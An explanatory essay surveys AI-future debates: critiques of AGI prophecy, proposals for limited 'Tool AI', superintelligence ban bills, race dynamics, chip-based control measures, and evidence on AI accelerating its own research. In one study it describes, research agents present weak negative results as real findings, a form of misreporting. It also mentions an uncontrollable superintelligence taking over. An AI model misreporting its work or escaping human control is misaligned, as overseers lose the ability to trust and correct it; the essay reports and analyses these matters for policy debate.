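Belief in a coming rescue can also change how people behave. In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, Karpf says he doubts that AGI is imminent mainly because the idea is so convenient. Political leaders are dismantling public institutions and the climate is warming, and a machine that could fix everything is supposedly about to arrive just in time. He compares this to a comic strip with the caption "And then a miracle occurs."

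Karpf finds the same way of thinking in science fiction writers and venture capitalists, who both reason backwards from an imagined future. An investor who assumes that AGI will arrive within ten years can work out that it will need a great deal of electricity and invest in companies trying to develop fusion power. This is reasonable for someone who can afford to lose most bets, but it would be reckless for a government to cut air traffic control staff on the assumption that AI will be able to do their work by the time they have gone.

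His clearest example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. According to Horgan, Altman has similarly said that a powerful superintelligence would make climate change fairly easy to deal with. Even if Altman is right, people still have to decide how much carbon dioxide to emit in the meantime.

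Waiting for AI to solve a problem can be a mistake even when it is certain to succeed. Suppose a coastal city can build a flood barrier now for $1 billion, or in ten years, with AI's help, for $100 million. Waiting saves $900 million. But if there is a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage over the ten years is $2 billion, more than twice the saving. If the yearly chance is only 0.5 percent, the expected damage falls to $500 million and waiting makes sense. So the strength of Karpf's criticism depends on how much harm is expected during the wait.

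The criticism also applies only to people who neglect existing solutions. Someone can expect AI to cure cancer and still support vaccination and clean energy today. A few remarks by executives don't show how common such neglect is.

Karpf's own advice is also a gamble. He accepts that the believers may be right, but wants people to concentrate on today's urgent problems and leave "potential transformative futures to our future selves". That works if those future selves have enough time to prepare. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, delaying preparations could do as much harm as delaying the flood barrier.

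### An objection to "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this dislike of prophecy, but the education writer Audrey Watters thinks they concede too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that the phrase still implies that technology moves inevitably towards progress. She writes that people hear from every side that they must accept AI, whether it brings doom or abundance, but she thinks they could refuse it.

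Watters draws on *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble's study of industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers were never neutral, because they needed the support of company owners and government agencies to practise their profession and so tried to anticipate what both wanted. Watters therefore thinks people should judge AI, including in schools, as a set of decisions about power.

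The objection is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, because *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects the idea that "normal" means predictable. But they say much more about adapting to AI than about refusing it. Their four stages of diffusion offer little help to a school that wants to keep chatbots out of its classrooms.

Watters is less convincing when she denies that AI works as advertised. She says she mostly doesn't follow news about AI, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with her description of it as snake oil. Her case for refusing AI doesn't depend on that claim, though. A school could reasonably reject a chatbot that writes excellent essays, since the pupils are there to learn to write their own.

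### Who decides, and on what evidence

The political criticism still applies even if the technology becomes as powerful as its builders expect. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power over humanity's future, whether or not AI threatens extinction. If Hubinger's estimate is right, a few companies are taking a greater than one-in-ten risk with the lives of people who never agreed to it, which makes the question of who decides more urgent than if AI were mostly hype.

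Thelot asks who would "be saved" if AI did bring paradise. The people who promise it are mostly wealthy Western men, and many of their promises, such as uploading one's mind or leaving the planet, suit people who could afford them. Altman says in an essay that he wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, but the essay doesn't commit his company to making it so.

The critics are also right to ask for better evidence. Farrell observes that AI companies have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced systems can do, so outsiders often have to take their word for it. This is less of a problem with mathematical proofs, which outsiders can check themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could check many claims about current models. But people can judge a forecast that AI will cure most major diseases within ten years only by its reasoning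 and by how well similar forecasts have done.

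## Proposals for a good future without superintelligence

Critics of the "machine god" narrative mostly explain why people should distrust it. Several researchers and engineers have also described the AI they would build instead. Most of them take superintelligence seriously, and some think it may be only years away, but they believe people can get most of what they want without it, at least for now.

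### Most of the benefits with less of the risk

Advocates of more limited AI argue that the benefits people hope for are mostly particular things, such as better medicines, clean energy and safer cars, and that limited AI can help produce each of them. This would be a middle course between superintelligence, with all its dangers, and a world that stops improving, which people often present as the only two choices. Limited AI is also easier to control. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does nothing until a scientist gives it a protein. If such tools can provide most of the benefits, a superintelligence would add a great deal of risk and relatively little further benefit.

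Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes this case at length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that biologists and chemists would make enormous gains with better tools, so medicine doesn't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He points out that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He admits that cures would take longer without superintelligence and acknowledges that this is a real drawback. But he argues for waiting because a catastrophe would be irreversible, and people could still build superintelligence later if they learned to do it safely.

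The strength of the argument depends on how much tools could improve the world and how likely a superintelligence is to go badly, and nobody knows either. Suppose the world is worth 100 points today, good tools would raise that to 180, a superintelligence that went well would raise it to 200, and one that went badly would reduce it to 0. Superintelligence would then be the better bet only if the chance of disaster were below 10 percent. If tools could raise the total only to 120, that threshold would be 40 percent. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to build a superintelligence, because they differ on how much they expect tools to achieve.

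### Keeping three abilities apart

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a personal assistant might be general and autonomous but not especially intelligent, and a brilliant question-answering system might be general but unable to act. He calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties "Tool AI" and would allow all of them, with more care for those that have two. He would forbid systems that combine all three until their developers could show that people can control them.

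Aguirre's plan starts with limits on computation. Governments would ban any AI output that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to produce, including the training of the model, and any system that ran faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. The total would include the training of any other AI that supplied data, so a company could not avoid the limit by training one model on another's answers. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Aguirre wants those chips to include locks like the ones that disable a stolen phone. The locks could verify a chip's location, block connections to unapproved chips, and shut the chip down unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence.

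These limits are looser than they sound. By Aguirre's figures, it would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach the speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second. OpenAI spent several million dollars on the 88 hours in which its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $3.5 million would pay for about 20,000 of them for that long, which is well within the limit. The limit would therefore allow remarkable science, but also large swarms of autonomous agents. Aguirre accepts that limits on computation would probably not prevent a dangerous AGI unless they were quite low. He intends them mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence.

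For AGI, he relies more on the courts. Developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A company could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Licensing would follow, with the toughest requirements for the most capable systems.

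Aguirre also wants engineers to give numerical guarantees of safety, as they do for aircraft. For example, they might prove mathematically that a person can always switch a system off. In early 2025, the proof software this required did not yet exist. That part of the plan looks much more practical since the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers would still have to define "harm" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

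### Services, scientists and defences

An older proposal would keep superhuman ability without concentrating it in one mind. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that researchers usually imagined superintelligence as an agent pursuing its own goals. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. The online forum LessWrong defines a service in his sense as AI that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Superhuman translation would qualify because the job ends when the translation is finished, even though it requires detailed knowledge of history, science and many other subjects.

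In Drexler's proposal, AI services could include research on better AI, and together they could do everything people expect from a superintelligence, so the proposal gives up very little capability. According to the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he regards agents as one kind of product that these services could supply and doesn't think progress depends on them.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would remove an AI's goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would develop theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The Scientist AI could also guard against dangerous AI agents built by others, by estimating the chance that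 a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Bengio and his colleagues also hope it could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a superintelligence safely.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more concerned with the order in which technologies arrive than with the design of AI. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he called for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without letting anyone control them. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. Developers could still build superintelligence under this proposal, but the world would be better protected. Aguirre also recommends d/acc.

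Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft's AI division, uses the word "superintelligence" in a narrower sense. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI that would mostly focus on particular problems, have limited autonomy and always serve people. One of its main examples is a "medical superintelligence" that would outperform doctors at diagnosis. This isn't a superintelligence by the definition used here, because it would be superhuman in only one field. Suleyman's proposal is therefore closer to Aguirre's than its name suggests, but he offered it as a direction for his company, not a law for everyone.

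### From a statement to draft laws

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction praises AI tools and defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Public figures called for the ban on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. The first signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

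Such a broad coalition could agree partly because the statement is short. It leaves open who would enforce the ban and how anyone would measure consensus. Later campaigns have asked for different things. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by unions, churches and safety groups, calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Team Human, a campaign led by popular online video creators, asks in *#TeamHuman* for a global slowdown through international agreements, but not for a ban.

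On September 8, 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill has little chance of passing the present Congress, although several employees of AI companies support it.

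Neither bill defines what it would ban the way the statement does. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition covering AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. But the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that anyone could easily modify to do so. That broader definition would ban AGI too, and prosecutors might argue that it covers models already on sale. The difference matters because violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

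The British definition is based on the damage an AI could do. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill applies to AI that could seriously harm national security by preventing the authorities from doing their jobs. This might include a narrow program that was extremely good at breaking into government computers and exclude a brilliant AI that only gave scientific advice. The definition is closer to what people fear, but a developer can't easily tell in advance whether a new model will meet it.

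### What each would allow in drug discovery

Three systems for finding an Alzheimer's drug show how the proposals differ. A molecule predictor estimates which compounds will bind to a protein. A research assistant has expert knowledge of nearly every field and suggests experiments, but a scientist decides which to run. An autonomous laboratory chooses experiments, orders materials and directs robots without asking anyone. It outperforms human biologists but can only do biology.

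All the proposals would allow the molecule predictor. Their rules imply different answers for the other two:

| Proposal | Research assistant | Autonomous laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Yes, if it stays passive and within the computing limits | Yes, under strict regulation, because it is narrow |
| Drexler's services | Yes | Yes, if each project has a fixed budget and end date |
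| Bengio's Scientist AI | Yes, if it has no goals | Not as a Scientist AI, which could only check the laboratory's plans |
| Buterin's d/acc | Yes | Yes, but vaccines and detection of outbreaks come first |
| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | Yes | Only with limits on its autonomy |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Yes | Yes, because it is not superhuman at nearly everything |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Possibly not, because of its breadth | Probably, once the new agency approves it |

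Patients would therefore lose less from a ban than they might expect. The assistant might be almost as fast as the laboratory. For example, if cells take two weeks to grow and a scientist takes a day to approve the next experiment, approval adds only about 7 percent to the time.

The molecule predictor, which everyone would allow, has its own dangers. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-design program to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes the same point about biological weapons. A ban on superintelligence would not address this danger. Buterin's defences address it most directly, and Aguirre would put even a narrow, passive AI with expert knowledge of viruses in a stricter category. Casar says his bill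 would also prohibit using AI to design biological weapons.

### Why tools become agents

Waiting for human approval adds little delay when cells take two weeks to grow. It slows work far more in software, where a test may take a minute and an agent can run hundreds in a day. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools for this reason, and because they can choose what to learn from. AI companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents. A tool can also be made into an agent without new training. If it gives good answers to the question "What should I do next?", someone can write a short program that repeatedly sends it that question and carries out the answers.

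Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan only a short way ahead, or that avoid questions about what to do. His better answer is liability, because it makes the dangerous combination of generality, capability and autonomy expensive for the company that would profit from it. But a company that expects to earn trillions of dollars may still accept the risk, especially if it could never pay for the worst harm.

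Bengio's design removes goals from the model, but a user could supply one from outside, so its safety would also depend on who had access and what they connected it to. Drexler's services could do the useful work in an economy, but an investor might still pay far more for one agent that would follow the instruction "make me money" indefinitely. Suleyman's limits would last only as long as a company was willing to lose customers to less cautious rivals.

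General models create another difficulty for Drexler's proposal. He wrote before a few large language models replaced the separate systems once needed for translation, programming, summarising and many other tasks. Many readers imagined his services as thousands of models, each trained for one job. Developers now usually train one general model and adapt it, which is cheaper and often works better.

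This weakens any proposal that depends on keeping AI narrow, including Suleyman's, because a medical system built on a general model may have many other abilities. Drexler's idea can still work if developers limit each job rather than the model's abilities. The same model could translate a contract, stop, and then start a new job with no memory of the old one. But a developer can remove such limits much more easily than it could teach AlphaFold to write emails. The problem is smaller for Aguirre, who accepts general systems if they are passive or less capable. He imagines a developer spending half its computing budget on general training and half on a few specialities, which would produce near-human general ability and superhuman skill in those specialities.

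### Whether rivals would hold back

The most common objection is that a country or company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Common Dreams reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was clearly rejecting limits, though he apparently didn't know the word's technical meaning, since he also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

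Aguirre replies that nobody can win a race to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, and that a race between the United States and China would only decide which country the machine took over first. If both governments believed this, neither would expect to gain by cheating. He notes that armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. But he admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

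Suppose a government values winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, a catastrophe at −100 and mutual restraint at 0. If its rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9 percent. If its rival races, it does better by racing too, however great the danger, provided that joining in gives it an even chance of winning and doesn't add to the danger. Two governments that both put the risk at 20 percent could therefore keep an agreement not to race, but only if each could see that the other was keeping it. A government that put the risk at 5 percent would want to break the agreement even with perfect inspections. Amodei's opposition to a halt shows how restraint can fail even among people who fear the technology.

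Restraint therefore needs inspection as well as a shared view of the danger. Aguirre thinks the necessary chip controls are practical because a few companies dominate production and the chips already have the features needed for a first version of the controls. AI company employees who signed a 2026 open letter were less optimistic. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *1200 من العاملين في الذكاء الاصطناعي يطالبون بضوابط لكبح جماح تطوره*, they warned that competition was pressuring companies and governments not to slow down, and that the technical tools and rules for managing the pace did not yet exist. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for restraint at the United Nations but asked for practical solutions.

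Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, proposes agreements between pairs of countries and a policy of deterring anyone from trying to build superintelligence. His organisation, ControlAI, drafted the British bill. He stresses that a ban would not restrict AI for defence and science, which should make it easier for governments to accept. But deterrence requires a credible threat, and a government that misread the purpose of a rival's data centre could start the kind of conflict it was trying to prevent.

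Buterin's proposal depends least on what rivals do, because clean indoor air and secure software benefit a country regardless. Bengio's system could also protect its users against other people's agents. Neither would stop a determined competitor from building a superintelligence, and it's doubtful that such defences would hold against one.

Attitudes may still change. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, asked the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on November 30 Burnham said he would use Britain's leadership of the G20 to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI by November 2027, with human control at every level of development, a much weaker measure than the ban he declined to support.

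### Enforcing a ban for decades

A ban that worked for five years might not work for fifty, because training AI could become much cheaper. Aguirre cites research finding that the price of computing fell by about 30 percent a year, while the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If both trends continued and applied to the most advanced AI, a system that cost $100 million to train today would cost about $170,000 in five years and $300 in ten. Inspectors who now need to watch a few giant data centres would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. The trends may well slow, but even much slower progress would create the same problem within a few decades.

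Critics argue that a permanent ban would require surveillance on a scale that only a tyranny could maintain. A government with the power to switch off computers could also switch off those of newspapers or opposition parties. Aguirre acknowledges that his scheme resembles a nationalisation of computing, but he considers it safer than letting governments merge with AI companies and take over the most powerful systems. Inspectors would receive measurements of computer use but not anyone's data or models. Several authorities could share control, with more than one having to sign a chip's licence.

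In a 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin suggested a stronger protection against abuse, an emergency brake that could cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and the approval would apply to every chip or to none. No government could use the brake to disable a rival's computers while its own kept running. The all-or-none rule also makes the brake unsuitable for a lasting ban on one kind of AI, since it would shut down the drug-discovery tools too.

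Aguirre mostly avoids the problem of keeping limits in place permanently, because he treats his as a way to gain time. He expects them to become harder to maintain, and he leaves open the possibility that humanity will eventually choose to build a controllable AGI, or even hand over power to machines that have proved wiser. The 2025 statement likewise sets conditions for lifting the ban. The American bill would make its prohibition permanent, so its supporters most need to explain how anyone could enforce it once training a superintelligence became cheap.

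## Whether AI can speed up its own development enough to run away

The time governments have to agree on limits depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. If each improvement leads to a bigger one, superintelligence could arrive soon after AI matches human researchers. If the improvements get smaller instead, AI could still advance very quickly, but only while people keep adding chips, money and ideas. AI already helps to build better AI, so the disagreement is about how much.

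### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose human researchers make an AI model better by one unit. The better model then helps them find a further improvement, worth a fraction g of the first. That improvement leads to another worth g², and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

| g | Total gain from a first push of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

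Below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the last, so feedback multiplies what people achieve, but progress stops if they stop contributing. At 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total keeps growing. Above 1, each round adds more than the last, which leads to an intelligence explosion.

The total rises steeply near the threshold. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, but raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 10. A loop that never reached the threshold could therefore still have dramatic effects. The formula also leaves out time. If g were 1.1 and each round took six months, the gain per round would take more than three and a half years to double, so even an explosion could start slowly.

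The research organisation Forethought gives the example of human population growth. More people came up with more ideas for growing food, and more food supported more people. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed, mainly because people have smaller families. A loop can therefore stay above the threshold for centuries and still drop below it.

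### Putting numbers on the loop

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR have tried to estimate the strength of the loop with seven other economists. In a July note for METR (2026), they explain that they avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people use it for any feedback at all and others only for full automation or ever-faster growth. Instead, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power. In their main estimate, the answer depends on three quantities:

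- How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both grown about threefold a year, so the economists assume that efficiency rises in proportion to effort.
- How much more capable models become when algorithms improve. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points.
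- How much more research gets done when models become more capable. The economists found almost no direct evidence about this.

The product of the three plays the same role as g, so they calculated how large the third would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. A gain of seven points would have to triple research effort, because tripling efficiency again takes three times as much effort. That is roughly 15 percent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

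The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a g of about 0.6.

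This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably exaggerated their gains. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point seems to be rising. In tests of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

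The calculation also shows that AI could take over all AI research and still advance more and more slowly, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's ability to find them. Good overlooked this possibility in his original argument, where he assumed that machines able to design better machines would certainly cause an explosion.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes it at length, METR saw staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on computing, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

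METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

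People outside AI companies cannot see all of the acceleration. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An earlier Anthropic document, which did not include the newest models, put the acceleration at 1.7 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found that models that reason at length before answering brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

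Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant. METR heard of few contributions AI had made entirely on its own, though it saw signs that these would soon matter more. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

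Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

A large gain in coding can produce a smaller gain in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents took over much of the typing, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a separate July note, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate the effect on a researcher who used to spend half the working day coding. Eight times the code would raise that researcher's output to about 2.8 times its earlier level (8^0.5), if the new code is as good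 as the old. Progress across the company rises by even less, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

Outsiders can check little of METR's work. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, which makes its judgment more credible, but its researchers disagreed about some of the findings, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

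The evidence for the doubling seems stronger than the evidence for its cause. The published interval excludes an unchanged rate, although the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The claim that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration depends much more on evidence the public can't see.

### Long tasks in tests, short tasks at work

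METR's time horizons also suggest rapid progress. Besides the 50 percent time horizon, METR publishes a stricter one for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent time horizon was 3 hours. Naam estimates about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five more points on the ECI.

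OpenAI's records of its own research tasks show its models succeeding reliably only on much shorter tasks than the four-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam reports that the models, working without human help, completed 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was about 15 minutes, one-sixteenth of the four-hour estimate, and July was no better than the average. An AI that completed 86 percent of its tasks would get through ten in a row only about 22 percent of the time, unless it could correct its own mistakes.

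Naam acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's researchers do different work from the tasks in METR's tests, and they may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would keep the success rate down. Researchers who step in early to save time would also make a model look less capable than it is. Still, the data are a good reason not to assume that a model with an 11-hour time horizon can do 11 hours of real research alone. Naam found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where AI helped with or led more than 90 percent of research tasks but had not completed any entirely on its own.

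Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but thinks an intelligence explosion would also require a major conceptual breakthrough, because each advance is harder than the last. He also argues that superhuman ability in mathematics doesn't bring superhuman judgment about everything else.

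### Two papers the experts rejected

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that researchers will hand whole projects to AI agents, that the results will advance the researchers' work, and that the faster research will produce agents that can take on still more. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could complete a whole project well enough to advance researchers' work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who call AI a normal technology, helped with the study, which looked at the kind of research that a computer can't easily check.

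They call their method a shadow evaluation. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and full internet access, but it couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the original paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's version.

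The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those in the original papers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

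The agents made poor use of criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewers' comments matched what the human experts later said, but the agents mostly added caveats to their findings when they should have designed better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But neither problem explains the unspent money or the excess pages. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, though stronger models have appeared since.

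*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes agents that also chose what to study. Two newer AI models reviewed the agents' five papers. One rated all five good enough for a workshop, which is less selective than a conference's main programme. The other was stricter, and neither clearly recommended any of the papers for the main programme. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty and clarity. AI reviewers may be poor judges of research, but the pattern resembles the one in the shadow evaluations.

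These failures are evidence that AI cannot yet run AI research alone. They are weaker evidence against a speed-up, because Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace using AI mainly as an assistant. A researcher with good judgment can choose the question, let the agent do the engineering, and abandon the project when it stops looking promising.

### Where the loop could lose strength

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but wasteful. He says a runaway loop requires that models can keep building better models, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that friction doesn't use up the gains. He thinks AI can already optimise a single measure well, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90 percent of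 the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He also expects more repetition and waste as companies use more agents, so he predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

Lambert made this prediction in March. A doubled rate does not look like a straight line, but he could still be right if the rate now stays at its new level. He also expected at least a year of rapid progress.

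Cunningham and colleagues describe one way a burst of progress could end. AI research can have weak links of its own if AI improves some parts of training a model but not others. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The loop could therefore briefly exceed the threshold and then fall back.

Computing power is the bottleneck that researchers discuss most. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI suggested ten times as many experiments but the company could not run more, most would have to wait. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to see how well researchers' ideas can make up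 for a shortage of computing. Their two models gave conflicting answers. There is also evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large models, so companies might need more chips to benefit from the next ones.

A shortage of data could also slow AI development. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that much of what AI developers and chip makers know exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks it would take months to collect enough material and longer to learn how to use it. Such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to overcome this by learning from far less data, as people do, and he thinks companies will pay whatever it costs.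 They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

METR saw none of these limits clearly affecting Anthropic, but a limit may not show until a company reaches it. The loop could also run away in only some fields. AI research depends heavily on coding and optimisation, whose results computers can check, so AI might improve quickly at those but slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover how to learn other skills quickly.

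### How progress can double without running away

A doubled rate of progress would not by itself show that an explosion has begun. Human researchers keep making new discoveries, and feedback multiplies the effect of each by 1/(1 − g), where g is the further progress that each unit of progress produces. With g at 0.5, AI would advance twice as fast as it would without feedback, and the rate would then stay at that level.

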